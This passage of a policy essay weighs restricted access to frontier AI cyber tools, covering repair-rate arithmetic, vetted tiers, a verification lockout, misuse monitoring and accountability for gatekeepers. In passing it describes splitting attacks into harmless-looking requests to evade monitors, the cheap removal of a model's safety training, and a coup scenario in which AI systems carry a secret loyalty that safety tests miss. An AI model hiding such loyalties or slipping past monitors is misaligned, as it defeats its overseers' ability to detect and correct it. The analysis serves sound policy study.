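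The attackers' skill matters more to the question of access than their nationality. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said the person who attacked the South Korean banks was not highly skilled and probably couldn't have worked on that scale without AI. If he is right, AI supplied skill that the attacker lacked, although the harm was far from catastrophic.

### What a six-month lead is worth

A temporary lead can still prevent harm if defenders use the time, which is the reasoning behind Toner's adaptation buffer. Suppose a restricted model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. That leaves 8,000 after one month, 6,400 after two, and about 2,600 after six. Attackers who get an equivalent model after six months would find about 2,600 usable flaws instead of 10,000.

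In general, if defenders fix a share r each month, the share left after L months is (1−r)^L:

| Fixed each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 66% | 53% | 28% |
| 20% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| 40% | 13% | 5% | 0.2% |

Doubling the repair rate removes about as many flaws as doubling the lead. If 10% of the remaining flaws are repaired each month, a twelve-month lead leaves 28% of the original flaws. At 20% a month, a six-month lead leaves 26%. Developers have limited control over when their rivals catch up, so paying for faster repairs may be more reliable than trying to extend the lead.

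The lead also shortens the time attackers have to use the flaws. If one flaw that attackers can use for one month counts as one flaw-month, the total with no lead is 10,000 + 8,000 + 6,400 and so on, or 50,000. With a six-month lead, the series starts at about 2,600 and adds up to 13,100, a reduction of 74%.

Well-run projects could plausibly fix 20% of their remaining flaws each month. Linux developers fixed 61 of OpenAI's 948 flaws in ten days, a pace of about 18% a month. But if installation takes three months, only fixes made in the first half of a six-month lead are installed before it ends. At the 20% rate, attackers can then still use 51% of the flaws.

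Some systems are never repaired. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 flaws are in old equipment that nobody maintains. About 4,100 flaws then remain after six months and 2,550 after a year, so the second six months of the lead prevent much less than the first. Repairing most of the flaws may also fail to stop an attacker who needs only one way in. If 26% of the original flaws still work and the attacker tries ten at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

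The lead may not end when a rival catches up with one model, because by then the developer may have a better one. Suppose a new restricted model appears every six months and reveals another 10,000 flaws, attackers stay six months behind, and defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. Attackers would then have about 3,550 usable flaws, including leftovers from earlier models, each time they caught up with the next model. If everyone got each model as soon as it appeared, attackers would have about 13,550. A six-month lag could therefore protect people for as long as it lasted, provided that defenders could keep up with a steady flow of new flaws.

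### Whether restriction is futile

Critics can fairly argue that restricting the best models is futile. Attackers with a few hundred dollars and a permissive model are already breaking into companies, and the operator whose attacks Opus 5.5 interrupted switched to another model. A lead of four to seven months is less time than many organisations need to find and fix all their vulnerabilities and install the patches, and legitimate researchers have to work under the restrictions in the meantime.

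ARTEX is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears. Microsoft found that the tool uses existing attack techniques. The agents mostly exploited leaked keys, weak passwords and systems with no login, along with some known types of software flaw. Many of these attacks would have been possible whether or not Anthropic released Mythos to everyone. They don't show that the attackers could find new flaws in a well-defended browser or operating system, which is the ability Anthropic is trying to delay.

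Better models could also make such attacks harder to detect. ARTEX is noisy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that tools like it "trade stealth for speed". Google's researchers called the current attacks unsophisticated but effective. In early November they expected stealthier attacks that run without human help to begin within three to six months. If they are right, these tools will stay fairly easy to spot for only a short time.

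CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month had ended. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but attacks seem to have spread quickly once a good harness was available. When use grows that fast, delaying access by even a few months can spare many victims.

A lead helps only if enough defenders get to use it. In June Anthropic had about 200 partners, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A small group can still protect many others if its members maintain widely used software. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added that month could affect more than 100 million people.

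For software, the case for restricting access temporarily is stronger than the case that restriction is futile, but it depends on the developer using the time to give more defenders access and speed up repairs. If a company kept a model from attackers for six months and few flaws were fixed in that time, it would mostly have delayed the damage.

A lead of a few months would help much less in biology. In six months, governments could buy respirators but could not install clean-air systems in most public buildings. If an open-weight model could guide an unskilled person through making a pandemic virus, people would keep their copies long after the lead had ended. All developers would have to leave that ability out of any model they published, for instance by removing the most dangerous material from the training data, as *BioTIER* recommends.

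## Who controls access, and who bears the cost?

Even a restriction that lasts only six months leaves some honest people without a tool they could have used well, and it gives somebody the power to decide who they are. The other approaches also cost harmless people something, and so does having no restrictions at all:

| Approach | Main cost to harmless people | Power it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Screening users | Refusals, delays and loss of anonymity | The screener chooses who has the technology |
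| Containment | Some useful work becomes impossible | The provider chooses what anyone can do with it |
| Monitoring | Loss of confidentiality, and mistaken bans | The provider can see what its users are working on |
| Defensive measures | Money and some inconvenience | Very little with air filters, but a great deal with Drexler's active shields |
| Unrestricted release | More attacks, including on people who never used the technology | Attackers gain power, and the developer gives up control |

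AI companies bear only a small part of the harm from their mistakes about who gets access. If OpenAI wrongly refuses a security researcher, it loses some revenue, but she may lose a contract, and the people whose software she would have checked stay exposed. If it wrongly approves an attacker, the victims bear most of the loss. A company may therefore refuse too many people or too few, depending on whether it worries more about bad publicity or lost sales.

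### Who gets left out

People who work alone lose the most from screening. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals apply for its higher cyber tiers, however good their record. Daybreak Blue, the tier open to individuals, made almost no difference to advanced requests in OpenAI's August tests. Small organisations can miss out too, because Anthropic limits Team plan customers to Defense Access, its lowest tier. They would need a different kind of account to apply for a higher one.

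Researchers complained in November that Daybreak Blue's limits put them behind attackers, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA, which didn't name the researchers or give any measurements. A researcher can download the same unrestricted open-weight model as an attacker, so the limits don't necessarily leave her with worse tools. But they deny her the head start that approved organisations get.

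By July, some researchers had given up on the restricted American models and were switching to open-source ones, some of them Chinese, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026). This also makes monitoring less useful, because the American companies no longer see what these researchers do and have fewer examples of legitimate work to compare with attacks.

OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. When it launched its programme in February, it said its safeguards might affect legitimate developers while it adjusted them. It is now working on looser safeguards for its Astra model under Daybreak Blue, and tells Blue users to choose GPT‑6 Sol or GPT‑6 Luna in the meantime. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, according to International Business Times. The subsidies help organisations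 that can't afford the models, but not individuals who aren't allowed to apply.

OpenAI says it aims to provide broad access. In its cybersecurity action plan, it rejects both unrestricted release and keeping the best models for a few selected organisations. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," said its researcher Fouad Matin, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But a company that approves some defenders and refuses others can hardly avoid picking winners and losers, so it can only try to choose them for good reasons.

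Daybreak Blue helps some of the people whom earlier safeguards obstructed. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that it closed the gap that had kept Hugging Face's defenders from using leading models during the July attack. But they would still have needed approval before the attack. Even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier would be too slow for a company whose attackers need only a few hours.

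Some rules exclude people for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous they are. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it refuses applicants under 18. These rules may reflect local law or the limits of identity checks, but they also exclude a talented 17-year-old who reports software flaws.

Restricting a security tool by country can eventually hurt the country that imposes the restriction. In the 1990s, US export rules led American companies to sell many foreign customers weaker encryption than they sold at home. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many websites and browsers still supported the weak version in 2015. That year, researchers published an attack called FREAK, which could force a connection to use the weak encryption even when both the user and the website were in the United States. Giving foreign defenders weaker AI tools could do similar damage,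 since people everywhere depend on much of the same software.

### The August lockout

In August 2026, some individuals lost their Daybreak Blue access. One of them, who had been approved for more than a month, wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that the access had disappeared without warning. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a technical problem had affected a limited number of people and told the user to apply again.

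The second application failed. OpenAI told the user that either it couldn't verify their identity or their account was ineligible, but didn't say which. Support then said it couldn't restore the old approval or change the new result. Another user exchanged more than 20 messages with OpenAI's AI support system and never learned why they had lost access.

These first-hand accounts come from only a few people, but OpenAI has confirmed the main point. It says on its help page that it corrected a problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It calls this "our error" and apologises, but doesn't say there how many people lost access or where they lived.

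The wording suggests that some of the original approvals may have been faulty. If so, OpenAI had a good safety reason not to restore them automatically. But it made everyone affected reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. Anyone in a place where OpenAI no longer offered Daybreak could not have regained access, even with a perfect record.

Its support staff still can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Explaining every check would help impostors, but an honest applicant who is refused without reasons can't tell whether the problem is a blurred photograph, the wrong country or a mistaken match to someone else's criminal record.

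### Monitoring and confidentiality

Monitoring can replace some of this screening, but the provider then sees more of its users' work. A hospital may send an AI model patient records, and a bank may send code that a thief could exploit. Such customers often want zero data retention.

Users have reasons to worry about stored records even if they trust the provider. An employee could read the records, a thief could steal them or a court could demand them. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because news organisations suing the company for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. The order didn't cover business customers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI did not store.

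Some attacks become visible only when an investigator compares many requests. Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days because, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it considers this "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow.

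Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* points out that a company can promise not to train on customers' data and still store it for a time. The 30-day rule concerns storage for safety checks, so a promise about training doesn't address a hospital's worry that someone might steal its records.

#### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a different approach in August, called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's older safety systems could check zero-retention customers' requests only one at a time. The new system looks for patterns across many requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

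Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes two versions of the system. In one, the customer keeps the records on computers it controls. In the other, which OpenAI was still developing in August, OpenAI stores the records encrypted and the customer controls the keys. In both, automated software examines the records and sends OpenAI a limited signal identifying the type of suspicious activity. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account.

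If the software detected that a customer had split an attack into harmless-looking questions, OpenAI would learn that the account showed signs of a cyberattack, but not what the questions were.

The customer can investigate the alert using its own records and choose what to show OpenAI in an appeal. If the alert is false, a hospital may have to choose between sharing confidential material and losing access. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false positives.

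The customer may also be the attacker. A front company would have no reason to hand over records that proved its guilt, and it might delete them. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says Anthropic and OpenAI differ in who holds the evidence. Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI keeps the alert and leaves the case with the customer. He thinks OpenAI's system is feasible but hard for outsiders to verify.

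A signal may be enough to suspend an account, but it would be much less useful for finding victims. When Anthropic investigated the GTG-1002 spies, it warned the organisations they had attacked. This would have been difficult without knowing what the spies had asked Claude to do.

OpenAI planned to start introducing the system in September, and at least some GPT‑6 Cyber customers could use it by late November. The system doesn't make ordinary ChatGPT accounts more private. The Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans never had zero data retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

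#### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic has since moved towards a similar compromise. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reported on 2 September that a new service, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible organisations, rather than Anthropic, would store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

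Anthropic expected to launch the service in the autumn. In early December it was still not generally available, and Anthropic was inviting organisations to register their interest.

Until it launches, the Cyber Verification Program normally requires customers to let Anthropic keep their data. But organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work with zero data retention. Because these organisations get looser safeguards and Anthropic keeps no records, Anthropic depends more heavily on having approved the right ones.

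The programme normally requires a person to be able to review automated safety warnings. Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers Claude and other companies' models, doesn't support this yet, so for now the only Bedrock customers who can join are those with an exemption from data retention. A small company without an exemption has to use another service or wait, even if it is willing to share its records.

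### Power over the gate

Vetted access gives a few companies a say in who can defend themselves well, and those companies can also change the terms. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This condition gives approved users some protection, but Anthropic decides whether a violation has occurred.

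A much larger danger would come from AI systems that could do most of the work of a government or an army. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that such systems could help a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A coup today needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. AI could remove that obstacle in three ways:

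- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that safety tests don't detect. The systems might then help with a coup after the armed forces had started to use them.
- Senior people in a company or government could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons, persuade people or attack computers.

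The last route is the most relevant to vetted access. If a company restricted its best model to its own leaders and a few officials, they would have an advantage over everyone who might resist them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend sharing the most capable systems with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access.

Vetted access can reduce this danger or increase it. Giving access to two hundred approved organisations spreads power more widely than limiting it to the developer's own staff, but less widely than opening it to the public. The approved users may be a weak check on the developer if they all depend on its servers and it can cut them off at will. Courts, legislatures and rival companies would need access that the developer couldn't withdraw so easily.

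Today's models are nowhere near capable of replacing an army, and even GPT‑6 Cyber is a tool for one kind of work. The coup argument is therefore a reason to set rules before companies build much more capable systems, not evidence that today's cyber tiers threaten democracy.

#### The government's role

Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier. This could improve the checks, because intelligence agencies may recognise a front company that Anthropic would miss. It could also make them less fair. A power company in Brazil that wanted to test its own grid might, in effect, need approval from a foreign government that would benefit from knowing the grid's weaknesses.

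Government red teams can apply for Anthropic's cyber programme, so the US government can be both a customer and a gatekeeper. A critic of the government would have good reason to ask whether officials could block an applicant for political reasons. There is no public evidence that they have done so, but Anthropic doesn't publish what role the government plays in a decision, and an applicant would find it hard to tell whether officials had blocked them.

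OpenAI says that conversations with federal and state security leaders and large companies informed its approach to access. Officials have less power over individual applicants when they advise on general rules than when they help review each application.

#### The liberal objection to surveillance

Bostrom's argument that some inventions would make worldwide surveillance necessary raises the same worry about governments on a larger scale.

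One liberal objection is that having the power to prevent a catastrophe doesn't give a government the motive to do so. Many governments keep farm subsidies that economists consider wasteful, because the subsidies benefit a small, organised group. A state that could watch everyone might use that ability mainly to stay in power, and might itself develop the weapons it was supposed to prevent. Its mistakes would also be harder to correct than those made in a world where many people make their own decisions.

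In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes have tended to soften when a leader died, and that the example of freer and richer countries made them harder to sustain. Better surveillance could help a regime find dissenters early. A world government would also remove the example of other countries, so a bad regime might last for a very long time.

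These objections are strong against a permanent system run by one authority but weaker against narrow or temporary measures, such as watching a few especially dangerous laboratories. Critics also suggest vaccines and protective equipment, which would be much better than mass surveillance if they worked. But Bostrom's argument concerns an invention that one person could use to devastate civilisation despite the available defences. To reject surveillance even then, someone would have to argue that it would fail, or that its dangers would be worse than the invention's.

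### When nobody controls access

People would still be harmed if no one controlled access. Someone whose medical records are stolen with an AI tool may never have used AI, and had no part in the decision to release the tool. The South Korean financial customers whose data was taken in the ARTEX attacks were in this position.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that testing one of the most capable models before publishing it is weak evidence of how safe it will be afterwards, because others can change it. In one experiment they cite, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2‑Chat with less than $200 of computing power.

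Open-weight models also reduce the power of gatekeepers. Toh and Jain accept that these models let people work privately on their own computers, make independent research easier and reduce dependence on a few companies. They think these benefits outweigh the risks for less capable models, but not for the most capable ones.

A restriction can be worthwhile overall and still be unfair. Suppose it costs 20,000 honest researchers $1,000 each, or $20 million in total, and prevents attacks that would have cost the public $50 million. The public gains more than the researchers lose, but the researchers bear the whole cost. Deciding faster, for instance, could cut the average cost of a refusal or delay to $200, which would save the researchers $16 million without letting in any more attackers. If attackers could use an equally good open-weight model instead, the restriction might prevent almost no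 attacks, and the researchers would still lose $20 million.

### Making gatekeepers accountable

Publishing the criteria for access is the easiest remedy. Anthropic lists in some detail the evidence each kind of organisation needs, while OpenAI describes broader factors, such as identity, risk and intended use. Anthropic's approach helps honest applicants prepare and outsiders notice unreasonable rules, but attackers can also use it to learn what to fake. Companies can reduce this problem by keeping their methods of detecting forgeries secret.

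Criteria don't help an applicant the company has misjudged. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again, which is useful if they have better evidence, but the same company makes the second decision. The US security clearance process offers more protection. Under Executive Order 12968 (1995), a person refused a clearance should get an explanation as detailed as national security permits and a chance to reply. They can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

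An AI company could set up a similar panel for its higher tiers. A panel would be too slow and expensive for every person who failed an automated identity check, but a trained employee with the power to correct mistakes could have helped the people OpenAI locked out in August. The company could let applicants keep working with ordinary safeguards during an appeal, so that a dangerous applicant would gain nothing by appealing.

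Appeals reveal mistakes only when applicants complain. An independent auditor could look for patterns across all the decisions, such as a high refusal rate for qualified people from particular countries. It could also submit fake applications, much as the MIT researchers tested DNA suppliers, to find out how often impostors get through. The auditor would have to see any advice officials gave to check whether a government had interfered. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to criticise it, so a regulator or several companies together should appoint the auditor.

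Another remedy is to require more than one person or organisation to approve a decision. Suppose that each of three independent reviewers wrongly approves 10% of harmful applicants and wrongly refuses 10% of honest ones:

| Rule for approval | Harmful applicants approved | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three must approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |
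| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two approvals out of three reduces both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, though the benefit would be much smaller if the reviewers relied on the same faulty identity check. Requiring all three approvals means refusing over a quarter of honest applicants, and it lets any one reviewer block somebody for a bad reason.

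The same rule could limit the gatekeepers themselves. A company could require approval from its security team and an outside body before it switched off safeguards for its own executives or gave a government exclusive access. This would address the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, because a leader would need to persuade people who don't work for them. The rule would work only if those people could refuse without losing their jobs.

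Toh and Jain would change who sets the rules. They propose three tiers based on how dangerous a system is. Anyone could use models meant for learning, even anonymously. Research models would require registration and identity checks as their capability increased, and the most capable models would be available only to vetted organisations that used them under supervision. A system's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. The system would be placed in the highest tier that any of these factors indicated, so a company couldn't avoid the restrictions by calling a dangerous model educational.

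One proposal is for an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to certify which tier each system belongs in. Developers can decide faster, but nobody checks their decisions. Legislators have more authority, but they are slow and their thresholds are crude. The proposal has not been tested in practice, and a national institute may not be independent of its government.

Tiers of this kind would spare the many people who use less capable models from unnecessary checks. The top tier would still need fair criteria, appeals and audits to decide who gets the most capable models. The body would also have to move systems down a tier as defences improved or equally capable models became freely available. Otherwise people would still be burdened by restrictions that no longer protected anyone.
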